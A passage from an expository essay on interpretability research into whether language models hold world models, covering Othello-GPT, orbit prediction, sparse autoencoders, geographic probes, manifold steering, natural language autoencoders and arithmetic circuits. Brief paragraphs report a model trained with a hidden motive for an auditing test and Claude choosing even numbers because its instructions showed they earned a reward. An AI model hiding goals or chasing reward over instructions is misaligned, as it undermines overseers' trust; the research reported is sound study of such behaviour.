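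Variety in the training data seems to explain much of this. The best routes include few side streets, and expert Othello players avoid most legal moves, so training only on these examples leaves much out. But variety didn't give the third taxi model a coherent map, and a follow-up suggests that the training task matters too. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), Zhong, Liao and colleagues trained transformers to predict several tokens ahead. They measured how similar a model's internal states were when two routes to the same goal had reached the same place. In small random networks of points and one-way links, the similarity was 0.29 with ordinary training and 0.44 when the model predicted four tokens at once. In networks laid out like city streets, it rose from 0.22 to 0.32.

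Training a model to predict further ahead can also teach it false connections. Zhong and colleagues trained a tiny network on two paths, from A through C to E and from B through D to E. Because C and D both lead to E, training on two steps at once strengthened a link from A to D that was in neither path. They therefore added a penalty that keeps the model's predictions close to the internal states it later reaches. They report that models trained this way produced more legal routes and resisted disturbances better, including on the Manhattan taxi data.

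### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a transformer that predicts the motion of planets has discovered Newton's law of gravitation. They trained it on ten million simulated solar systems, and its predictions for new ones were almost perfect. They then trained it a little further on a few examples of the force on a planet and looked at how it filled in the rest. According to Newton, the force between a sun of mass $m_1$ and a planet of mass $m_2$ at a distance $r$ is

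$$F = G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

The model predicted forces poorly. The researchers used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. For one sample of solar systems, it found that the predicted force was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. For other samples, it found different formulas that were also nonsense. A simpler method given the true masses and positions recovered Newton's law every time.

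The orbits may not have contained what the model needed, because a planet much lighter than its sun follows the same path whatever its own mass, yet the force on it depends on that mass. The formula was still wrong after Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this problem by adding simulations in which two bodies of similar mass circle each other, and by using a version of their test that makes constants such as mass easier to pick up.

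They applied the same idea to Othello. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, trained the model on a hundred labelled examples, and checked whether it gave the same label to different lists of moves that lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.70, no better than an untrained one at 0.71, and it was worse than the untrained one at telling different boards apart. They also trained Mamba, another kind of network, to output the whole board. Its boards often had some discs wrong but frequently had exactly the right legal moves. They conclude that all the kinds of network they tested, including transformers, tend to group positions by which moves can come next. They also cite a 2024 LessWrong post that describes Othello-GPT as having learned a "bag of heuristics".

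This is compatible with the results of the edits because the experiments measure different things. Li's and Nanda's groups showed that a board in the activations controls which moves the model predicts. Vafa and colleagues showed that the model doesn't readily use the board when it learns a new task from a hundred examples. A representation can guide move prediction and still be of little help with other tasks, which is a deficiency by the standard of functional understanding. A model that uses a collection of local rules could also still have a board, since those rules may be how it computes the board.

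In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the model in the orbit study had failed. The model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, with nothing to indicate that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places. They examined its embeddings and found that it had learned only a blurred map of space, which left it little chance of finding a law that depends on a planet's distance from the sun.

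New transformers were given the coordinates as ordinary numbers, with noise added during training so that small errors would not build up. These models predicted orbits well, and what they represented depended on how much of the past they could use. With 100 earlier positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect) and the force less well (about 0.9). With two positions, the pattern reversed, and the score for the force rose to 0.999. Under Newton's laws, two recent positions are enough to predict the next one when the time between them is short. The models that used 100 positions represented orbits somewhat as Johannes Kepler had before Newton, when he described them as ellipses without explaining them by a force.

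Liu and colleagues used a simpler simulation, with one planet at a time and the same sun throughout, and they probed the model's internal states without editing them. Still, their reply changes how the original failure should be interpreted, because the transformer could represent gravitational force but did so precisely only when the researchers took away an easier method. The easier method also predicted better over long stretches, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise. Beckmann and Queloz reserve "principled understanding" for when a model replaces memorised facts with a compact mechanism that connects them. An ellipse arguably qualifies, since it connects all of a planet's positions, though it can't be used to predict what would happen if a second star passed by.

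### From small models to large ones

Othello-GPT is small, but one clear counterexample is enough to refute the claim that training on sequences of symbols can never produce more than statistics about those symbols. The taxi models refute the claim, sometimes made by defenders of language models, that predicting so well requires a coherent model of the world. Neither result shows whether a large language model resembles Othello-GPT or the taxi models on a given subject.

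Results from Othello are especially hard to extend to language because a list of moves determines the whole board, while ordinary text leaves almost everything open. "Alice has gone to the shop" doesn't say which shop or what she is wearing, and the next paragraph may be about somebody else, or be fiction. People also write down what they find worth mentioning, which makes human text more like championship games than random ones and is a reason to expect gaps in what large models represent. But large models train on far more varied material than any of the taxi models did, and the work by Liu's and Zhong's groups shows how much can depend on the format of the data and the training task.

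Vafa and colleagues also ran their 2024 tests on large language models, using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the seating. They then gave it two different sets of clues that left the same seatings open, and asked whether five further statements were possible under each set. The test was strict, since a single statement treated differently under the two sets meant failure, and GPT-4 passed in only 21 per cent of cases. If its answers were independent of one another, that score would correspond to consistency on about 73 per cent of single statements. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

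## How large language models represent concepts

Researchers who study Othello-GPT know in advance that they are looking for 64 squares, each black, white or empty. Nobody has a comparable list for a large language model, and a probe can only detect a property that somebody has already thought of and labelled. In much of the work on large models, researchers therefore first extract many directions from the activations and then try to work out what each one represents.

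### Many concepts in few dimensions

Most neurons in a language model, each a single number in a layer, respond to many unrelated things rather than to one concept. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, give the usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis. On this view, a model stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions can't all be at right angles to one another, and each neuron helps to represent many different things.

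A plane has room for only two directions at right angles to each other, but it can represent three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The reading for each feature is the dot product of the vector with that feature's direction, with negative results set to zero. If only the first feature is present, the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the first two are present, the vector is their sum, (0.5, 0.87), and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which are too low but still identify the right features. If all three are present, they cancel out and the information is lost.

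Superposition works as long as few features are present at once, which is usually true of text. A sentence about a bridge, for example, is rarely also about tax law. Superposition also works much better in spaces with many dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, two randomly chosen directions are typically within about a degree of perpendicular, so a model can store far more than 4,096 features with little interference.

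A sparse autoencoder is a separate, small network that tries to undo this packing. Researchers run a large amount of text through the language model and record the vector $x$ at some layer for each token. The autoencoder turns $x$ into a much longer list of strengths $f_i$, one for each entry in a dictionary of directions $d_i$ of length one, and then rebuilds the vector from them:

$$f_i=\max(0,\;w_i\cdot x+b_i),\qquad \hat{x}=c+\sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

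Training adjusts $w_i$, $b_i$, $c$ and the directions themselves to make the following sum small:

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises a poor copy, and the second penalises using many directions at once. With the three directions above (and $c=0$), the exact copy of (0.5, 0.87) with the smallest penalty uses the first two at full strength and omits the third, which is the right answer.

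The directions have no names at first, so a person or another model reads the passages in which a direction is most active and writes a label that fits them. Šekrst and Geld point out that training does not reward directions for being readable, so a dictionary is intelligible only because of this later step. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI automated the labelling of neurons and scored each label by how well it predicted where the neuron would be active. They warned that the score cannot distinguish a label that describes what the neuron does from one that describes something correlated with it. If every text about France in the sample is also about wine, "France" and "wine" will score equally well, but one of them will predict poorly on new texts.

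### The Golden Gate Bridge

The best-known feature is the one for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic released in 2024. Beckmann and Queloz recount how Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found it among millions of features they extracted from the model with sparse autoencoders. The feature activated on the bridge's name, descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", mentions of the bridge in other languages and images of it. A feature for bridges in general, or for famous landmarks, would also have activated on all of these, so Templeton and colleagues checked what else activated it. They found that it activated most strongly only when the bridge was in the text or picture.

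The researchers also held the feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, Claude normally answered that it had none, but now it said that it was the Golden Gate Bridge and described its orange colour and suspension cables. It also kept returning to the bridge in other conversations, whatever the topic.

The intervention shows that the feature affects the model's output, unlike the third number in the toy model, which later matrices multiplied by zero. But the test is crude because a value ten times the normal maximum never occurs when the model runs undisturbed. The experiment therefore shows that the direction can dominate the output, but not how the model uses it at ordinary strength. Claiming to be a bridge is also not a sensible use of information about one. Šekrst and Geld prefer a more precise experiment as their standard, in which researchers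 replaced a "Texas" feature with a "California" one and the model named Sacramento instead of Austin as a state capital.

The range of inputs a feature responds to is better evidence about its content. Beckmann and Queloz also describe an "eye" feature that responds to descriptions of eyes in several languages, to the colon in ":)", to the carets in "^_^", and to code that draws eyes. A colon and the word "eye" have no tokens in common. We would expect a model to use one direction for both if it groups its inputs by what they are about, but not if it records only which forms tend to follow which. Another feature, for transit infrastructure, responds to trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes. These features are showpieces, so we can't infer from them how many of the millions of others are as tidy.

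### Maps of places and dates

Researchers have also looked for whole systems of related concepts. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran newspaper headlines and the names of places, historical figures and works of art through Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta. They trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude, or a date, from the vector at the last token of each name. The table gives their results for the largest model. $R^2$ is the share of the variation that a probe explains. For each item, the error is the share of items that the probe places closer to that item's true location or date than it places the item itself, so random guessing would score 0.5.

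| Names | $R^2$ | Error | Error for groups left out of probe training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Places in the United States | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Places in New York City | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Headlines | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

The last column is there because Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that a probe could produce a map the model doesn't have. If the model had only a yes-or-no feature for each country, a probe could multiply the "France" feature by 46, the "Iceland" feature by 65 and the "Kenya" feature by 0, add the results and get a decent latitude for every place, but the latitudes would come from the probe's weights. To check for this, they left out a whole country (or state, borough, century and so on) when training the probe, then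 tested it on places there. The probe put them in roughly the right direction from other countries but in the wrong spot. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model has a map of its own.

Later work has made the map look less precise. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, applied the same kind of probe to static word vectors, an older technique that gives each word one fixed vector based on the words it appears near. Averaging the vectors of the words in a place's name gave an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59. Static vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which distinguish Paris from Paris, Texas, reached 0.79. On the same places, the smallest Llama-2 scored about 0.9. Half of its predictions fell within 758 kilometres of the true location, compared with 2,448 kilometres for the article vectors.

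Barenholtz also looked at which words indicate a place's position. The vectors for places further east lie closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", and those for places further west lie closer to "ucla" and "purdue". A probe can use these words to estimate longitude, even though none of them states it. Emotions pose the same problem. Anthropic's researchers reported features for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, based on stories whose writer was not allowed to name the emotion. But a story about grief still contains other words associated with grief. Barenholtz took similar stories about twelve emotions, averaged the static vectors of their words, and picked the right emotion for 41 to 51 per cent of them, when chance would give 8 per cent.

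Most of Llama-2's advantage over static vectors came from choosing the right country. Guessing the average position of each place's country would score 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, better than Llama-2. Within countries, Llama-2's predicted latitudes correlated with the true ones at only 0.35. When Barenholtz left whole continents out of the probes' training data, every probe on word vectors or model activations did worse than guessing the same average position for every place.

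One of Barenholtz's results is evidence for a map. He removed from Llama-2's activations everything that a linear formula could predict from a place's country. A new probe could no longer predict where in the world a place was, but it still partly predicted the order of places within a country, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. After he also removed what static vectors could predict, the correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39. The model therefore has some geographical information beyond a list of countries and a simple record of neighbouring words.

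*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the same probes with predictions based on the spelling of a name. For places in the world and the United States, spelling accounts for half to two-thirds of the original $R^2$. The probes explain 63 to 77 per cent of the variance that spelling does not. (If spelling scored 0.6 and a probe 0.9, the probe would explain 0.3 of the remaining 0.4, or 75 per cent.) For New York City, the scores are too low to show whether the models contain a map or only use clues in the names. Larger models may simply be better at using these clues, rather than forming detailed maps of single cities, as Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested they might.

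Gurnee and Tegmark also tested whether a model uses this kind of information. They found single neurons that track places or dates, and they fixed one of the date neurons at different values while a smaller Llama-2 completed sentences saying that a work "was written in 19". The predicted decade changed for the song, film and book they tried. This is good evidence that the model uses that neuron to predict dates, but it doesn't show that the model uses its information about longitude.

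Barenholtz treats word associations as the alternative to a model of the world. But learning where Kenya is from the words around its name doesn't rule out representational understanding if Llama-2's states for places are related to one another roughly as the places are. This evidence suggests that they are for countries, but only loosely for towns. Llama-2 is a 2023 model, so these experiments don't set an upper limit for current models.

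### Circles and curves

Latitude can increase along a straight line, but months can't, since December would end up as far as possible from January. In language models, months lie on a circle. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the circle to a regularity in text: how often two months occur together depends only on the time between them. Under the training methods that Huh and colleagues considered, where dot products follow such counts, the dot products of the month vectors must also depend only on the gap. Twelve evenly spaced points on a circle satisfy this:

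$$v_k=\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{12},\;\sin\frac{2\pi k}{12}\right),\qquad v_j\cdot v_k=\cos\frac{2\pi(j-k)}{12}$$

January and February get 0.87, as do June and July. January and April get 0, and January and July get −1. Years, which don't repeat, form an open curve for a similar reason. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other symmetries and derives the circle of fifths from how musical chords occur together.

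The text has this symmetry because the months recur in a cycle, although a model can form the circle without having grasped anything about calendars. Karkada and colleagues also removed every sentence that named two months, and the geometry persisted. They prove that this happens when a hidden variable controls which words occur together. For months, the season is a natural candidate, since mentions of snow, harvests and school holidays would place January near February even if no sentence named both. The shape therefore reflects something about what the words stand for, and doesn't depend on any particular set of phrases.

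Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an overview by a company that studies the inside of AI models, describes many such shapes. In image models, colours lie on a smooth surface whose dimensions are hue, saturation and lightness. Language models represent the days of the week and numbers on circles, and Llama 3.1 8B uses the number circles for addition, according to Goodfire's *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026).

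Sparse autoencoders represent curves poorly because they can use only straight directions. In Goodfire's example, a model arranged words along a curve by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". A sparse autoencoder split this curve into more than twenty features. Some of their automatic labels were names such as 'Words beginning with "Hor"', while others referred to human evolution, the sides of triangles and the parties in a lawsuit. A researcher who read only the labels would not learn that the model had arranged the words by sound.

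### Steering along the curve

None of this shows that the shape of a curve affects the model's behavior. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues tested this in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (May 2026). They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. For each day, they averaged the layer 28 vectors over all the questions with that answer, then fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages. They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs, treating the probabilities for the seven days as coordinates. Both curves were loops with the days in order. The outputs form a loop because when the model answers "Friday", it gives most of the remaining probability to Thursday and Saturday. The months also formed loops, while letters of the alphabet and people's ages formed open curves.

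Wurgaft and colleagues then replaced the vector at layer 28 with a series of points between two answers, such as Tuesday and Friday, and recorded the outputs. Along the curve, the probability moved from Tuesday to Wednesday, then to Thursday and Friday. Along a straight line, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any day. On a perfect circle, the midpoint of the straight line from Tuesday to Friday is only about a fifth of the radius from the centre, where the model's vectors don't normally lie.

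In the table, the first two columns of numbers give the correlation between distances in the activations and distances along the output curve. The last two give the total deviation from the model's natural outputs during steering.

| Concept | Match along the curve | Match in a straight line | Deviation along the curve | Deviation in a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
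| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, steering along the curve kept the outputs 2.8 times closer to natural ones. Some of this was bound to happen, because the curve passes through the average vector for Wednesday and a path along it will therefore produce "Wednesday" on the way. Layer 28 is also near the end of the model's 32 layers, where one would expect the activations to resemble the outputs.

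The researchers' reverse test is more informative. They started with a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it. The paths they found followed the activation curve much better than a straight line did, with an $R^2$ of 0.77 against 0.42 for days and 0.78 against 0.23 for letters. The fit for ages was weaker, at 0.47 against 0.24.

They also used a task in which the model had to infer the geometry from the prompt, not from the words' ordinary meanings. They placed unrelated words on a five-by-five grid and gave the model a long list of words from a random walk across it. The model's vectors for the words came to form a curved sheet laid out like the grid. By steering along the sheet in one direction, the researchers could change the row that the model predicted from without changing the column.

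These experiments strengthen the case that the geometry carries content. They show that the distance between two states, and what lies between them, predict how the output changes from one to the other, whereas amplifying the Golden Gate Bridge feature shows only that one direction has one effect. This is close to what representational understanding requires, though only for small and very orderly sets of concepts.

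### Turning activations into sentences

All these methods leave researchers with directions or shapes to interpret. In May 2026, Anthropic introduced one that produces sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two modified copies of the language model they want to study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a single activation vector $h$ in place of a word's embedding, inside a prompt that asks for a description of it, and writes a few short passages. The second, the reconstructor, receives only these passages and has to produce the original vector. Training rewards the verbalizer when the reconstructor's attempt $\hat{h}$ is close to $h$. The usual score is

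$$1-\frac{\text{average of }\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2}{\text{average of }\lVert h-\bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the mean of all the vectors. A perfect copy scores 1, and always answering with the mean scores 0. An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, so the researchers first train both copies on summaries, written by Claude, of the text that led up to each vector. This gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

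In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The descriptions already mentioned a rabbit at the end of that line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words. They then used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors and added the difference to Claude's activations. Claude then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

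The edit contained the word that came out, so it might simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. Claude had to give an odd number, but its instructions showed that even numbers earned a reward, and it usually gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, Claude gave odd numbers much more often. They conclude that the description captured what Claude believed about its situation. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the choice, but note that the edit would have the same effect if the state were a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs rather than a belief.

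Sentences can also express things that have no entry in a dictionary of features. Anthropic's announcement *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which an AI investigator had to find the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. Without access to the training data, the investigator succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with natural language autoencoders and in under 3 per cent with other tools. Sparse autoencoders had features for individual quirks, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the motive behind them.

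But many of the sentences are false. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' couplet experiment, for example, the descriptions quoted lines that weren't in the prompt. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, reports an accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 of 64 per cent for claims about a text's theme, 28 per cent for claims about people and other named things, and 24 per cent for details. Readers can check these claims against the text. Claims about what the model is thinking are much harder to check, and there's no obvious reason to expect them to be more accurate.

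Šekrst and Geld argue that the training doesn't require true descriptions. The reconstructor needs a text that identifies the vector, and a text can do that without describing it, just as a number plate identifies a car without showing what it looks like. The Alignment Forum post tests this on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, using deliberately false summaries that Claude wrote for the first stage of training. The finished system scored 0.68, almost as high as a normal system's 0.70, although 99.3 per cent of its claims were wrong. Even in the normal system, the share of accurate claims fell from 21 to 7.6 per cent during the later training.

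A description may need only a little truth to score well. Even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and a system that described only the end of the text scored 0.67. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed 1,517 specific claims from another version for a Qwen model, one at a time, and found that the reconstruction depended noticeably on only about 2 per cent of them. The true figure is higher because the test misses some claims that matter, but the score seems to depend much more on the gist of a text than on its facts. In artificial stories where Dingeto knew the truth exactly, the two copies also developed private codes, which were false statements that the reconstructor had learned to rely on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such codes in their systems for Claude, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating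 them into French lowered the score only slightly.

Anthropic advises reading the descriptions for themes and confirming anything important by other means. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also give more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens, because these are more often true. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, made the descriptions considerably more accurate by rewarding true claims in a short final stage of training. Rewarding true claims throughout training made the descriptions vague. The two researchers also found that long training made the descriptions less useful for some purposes, even though the reconstructions kept improving.

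Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book, or the native language of someone writing in English. With almost every wording of the question, the model did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. The verbalizer may have added some information that wasn't in the activations. But if most of the information was already there, the model had picked up things about the writer that it could not report when asked. In that case, it had more representational than functional understanding of the writers, and a probe or a description would have overstated what it could do.

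## How large models compute with their representations

Finding a representation explains only part of what a model does, because the rest depends on the procedure that uses the representation. Addition is a good first case because everyone agrees on the right answers, and because Chollet uses it as an example of an exact rule that a chain of geometric transformations captures badly. Rotation, however, is a geometric operation that adds whole numbers exactly.

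### Adding by turning

Place each whole number $n$ on a circle of period $T$, much as a clock places the hours on a circle of period 12:

$$p_T(n)=\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\;\sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right)$$

Going up by 1 means turning by $360/T$ degrees, and $T$ steps lead back to the start. To get from $a$ to $a+b$, one turns the point for $a$ by the angle that belongs to $b$. Call the two angles $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Turning by $\beta$ moves the point (1, 0) to $(\cos\beta,\sin\beta)$ and the point (0, 1) to $(-\sin\beta,\cos\beta)$. The point for $a$ is $\cos\alpha$ times (1, 0) plus $\sin\alpha$ times (0, 1), so it moves to

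$$\cos\alpha\,(\cos\beta,\sin\beta)+\sin\alpha\,(-\sin\beta,\cos\beta)$$

This must be the point at the angle $\alpha+\beta$. Comparing the coordinates gives

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta)=\sin\alpha\cos\beta+\cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

A network that has the coordinates of $a$ and $b$ therefore only needs to multiply and add to get those of $a+b$. It can then score each possible answer $c$ with a dot product, as the last step of a transformer does anyway:

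$$p_T(a+b)\cdot p_T(c)=\cos\frac{2\pi(a+b-c)}{T}$$

The score is 1 if $c$ equals $a+b$ or differs from it by a multiple of $T$, and lower otherwise.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that a small transformer learned this method on its own. They trained it to add pairs of numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 whenever the sum is 113 or more, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They used 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs for training.

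The network used five circles. On a single circle of 113 points, the right answer would score 1 and an answer off by one would score 0.998. On the network's five circles, going up by 1 means turning by 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 steps, each 1/113 of a full turn. If the five scores simply add up, the right answer gets 5 and an answer off by one gets about −2.

The evidence for this account is unusually complete. Removing any of the five frequencies from the network's output made its predictions much worse, while keeping only those five cut its prediction error by 70 per cent. Nanda and colleagues also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in the feed-forward layer with short formulas made of sines and cosines, without changing the network's accuracy.

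### From memorising to a rule

The network began by memorising. It soon got every training pair right, but it failed on the other pairs until it had gone through the training data about 10,000 times. Its accuracy on those pairs then rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call such a delayed jump "grokking". Beckmann and Queloz recount that somebody discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on vacation.

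The network started learning the rule well before the jump. Nanda and colleagues repeatedly deleted the five frequencies during training and measured how much worse the network did on pairs it had trained on. Deleting them should disrupt the rule but have little effect on memorised answers. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network didn't depend on those frequencies. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400 it depended on them increasingly, although its visible performance barely changed. It lost the memorised answers and succeeded on new pairs only after that.

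Training included weight decay, which keeps shrinking all the parameters. The rule works with smaller parameters than the memorised table does, so this pressure favours it. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never made the jump. Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, likewise explain grokking through two kinds of circuit, one that memorises and one that generalises. (A circuit is a group of a model's parts that together perform some task.)

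Multiplication can also work by turning, as *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows for another small transformer. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 from the first to the sixth are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, which covers every number except zero. To multiply 2 by 6, one adds their places in this list, 2 and 3, and looks up the fifth entry, which is 5, the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. Researchers had thought that networks multiplied in a much less orderly way because their analyses used mathematics suited to addition. The method a network learns also depends on the details of training. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites a case in which different settings produced different mechanisms for the same sums.

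These results count against the claim that training can't find an exact rule. The network didn't need to remember a similar sum to solve a new one, because the same rotation works for every pair of numbers. But the rule covers only 113 numbers, and a 114th would have no place on the circles without further training, so the result falls far short of what Chollet calls extreme generalization.

### Six months after August

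Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B works out the month six months after August by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and turning 14 into February. It does this even though it represents the months on a circle, where going halfway round from August would also lead to February.

They asked the model about months, weekdays and hours of the day. For intervals of up to one full cycle, it was right 82, 92 and 97 per cent of the time, respectively. The researchers then looked for where the model combines the two inputs. When they replaced the starting month in the vector at the last position just before the feed-forward step of layer 18, the model answered as though the question had named the new month. Just after that step, this mostly stopped working, but they could replace the answer instead.

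They transplanted activations between different kinds of question to find out what the step produces. When they copied the relevant part from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", about as often as it answers comparable questions correctly without a transplant. When they copied activations from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, the model completed it with 14, or sometimes 114. Transplants from months to sums gave the predicted number over 60 per cent of the time and never produced a month. Month questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 9 and 21 for September, also led to different numbers.

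The circle of months appears at the last position only around layers 22 to 25, after the addition. Wurgaft and colleagues steered along it at layer 28. The circle affects the answer, but the model seems to use it to store the result rather than to compute it.

Llama does the addition on several circles at once, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The table shows 6 + 8 worked out on five of them.

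| Period | Angle of 6 | Angle of 8 | Sum of the angles | Numbers at that angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0, 2, 4, 6, … |
| 5 | 72° | 216° | 288° | 4, 9, 14, 19, … |
| 10 | 216° | 288° | 144° | 4, 14, 24, 34, … |
| 20 | 108° | 144° | 252° | 14, 34, 54, 74, … |
| 100 | 21.6° | 28.8° | 50.4° | 14, 114, 214, … |

The largest circle could identify 14 by itself if it were precise enough, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart. They are on opposite sides of the smallest circle. When the researchers switched off just the two neurons that handle whether a number is odd or even, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours. None of these circles distinguishes 14 from 114, which is consistent with the model sometimes answering 114.

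Only 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the neurons in that layer, perform most of this computation. Setting them to zero cut the model's accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 per cent, while setting all the other neurons in the layer to zero left it at 86 per cent. The neurons that matter for months and weekdays are all among the 28.

Feucht and colleagues also steered the sum directly. In "What is four months after March?", the sum is 7, so giving the circles the angles for 6 should change the answer from July to June. This steering moved the answers to every type of question towards the intended target, even though the researchers had found the circles using only ordinary addition problems. But they had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size. In *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of the work, Goodfire says in a footnote that this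 leaves the story "compelling, but incomplete".

The transplants are better evidence because they used activations at their natural size. They strongly suggest that the model reaches 14 as an intermediate step. They don't show that the circles make up its whole representation of 14, and the need for such large circles suggests that later layers also rely on something else.

The researchers didn't work out how the model gets from 14 to February, a step where it often seems to go wrong. Transplants showed that it had the right sum in 63 per cent of the cases where it answered questions such as "twenty months after October" incorrectly. It also failed when asked directly for remainders after division by 7, 12 or 24. A person who could name the month six months after August but couldn't subtract 12 from 14 would seem to have learned a trick.

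### Rules of thumb

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, reached a less favorable conclusion about four models, including Llama 3 8B, which is closely related to the model in the previous experiments. They gave the models short problems such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced the activations of one component at a time to find which components mattered. About 200 neurons in each later layer were enough for most of the correct answers.

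The researchers plotted when each of these neurons was active. One was active in subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. The activity of others depended on whether a number was even or fell within some interval. An automatic procedure matched 91 per cent of the neurons to patterns like these. Each pattern adds a little to the score of 158, and together they make that score the highest, though no single pattern identifies 158 as the answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models neither follow an algorithm nor recall stored answers.

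They tested this by switching off all the neurons that matched one pattern. Accuracy fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points on problems the pattern applied to, and by less on other problems. The problems the model got wrong had, if anything, more relevant neurons than those it got right, but these neurons supported the right answer slightly less. The patterns built up gradually during the training of Pythia-6.9B, a model whose developers published its intermediate stages. The researchers found no sign that the model had used a different method earlier, and nothing like the replacement that happens in grokking.

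Part of this disagreement is about how to describe the same neurons. A neuron that is active for even numbers looks like a rule of thumb, but it could also be half of a circle of period 2. Feucht and colleagues found that neurons with the same period add up to an arrow that points at the right answer, a pattern that classifying each neuron separately would miss. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, also found evidence that three models add by rotating on a helix, which combines circles with a straight line.

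For the addition of small numbers, then, "bag of heuristics" probably understates what the models do. But Nikankin and colleagues studied all four arithmetic operations and found that about 45 per cent of the neurons important for each one were specific to it. The circles don't explain those neurons, and a neuron that responds more strongly to results between 150 and 180 doesn't look much like part of an algorithm. They also point out that their models put several digits in one token, and that a model that reads one digit at a time might work differently.

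### Where carrying goes wrong

Children learn to add long numbers from right to left so that they know what to carry, but a language model writes the leftmost digit first, so it has to work out any carry into that digit before it writes the digits to the right.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied this in Qwen3-4B, which does read numbers digit by digit. They gave it 10,000 problems, each with three ten-digit numbers to add. They suggest that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity,

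$$\Phi=\frac{r_1}{10}+\frac{r_2}{100}+\frac{r_3}{1000}+\dots$$

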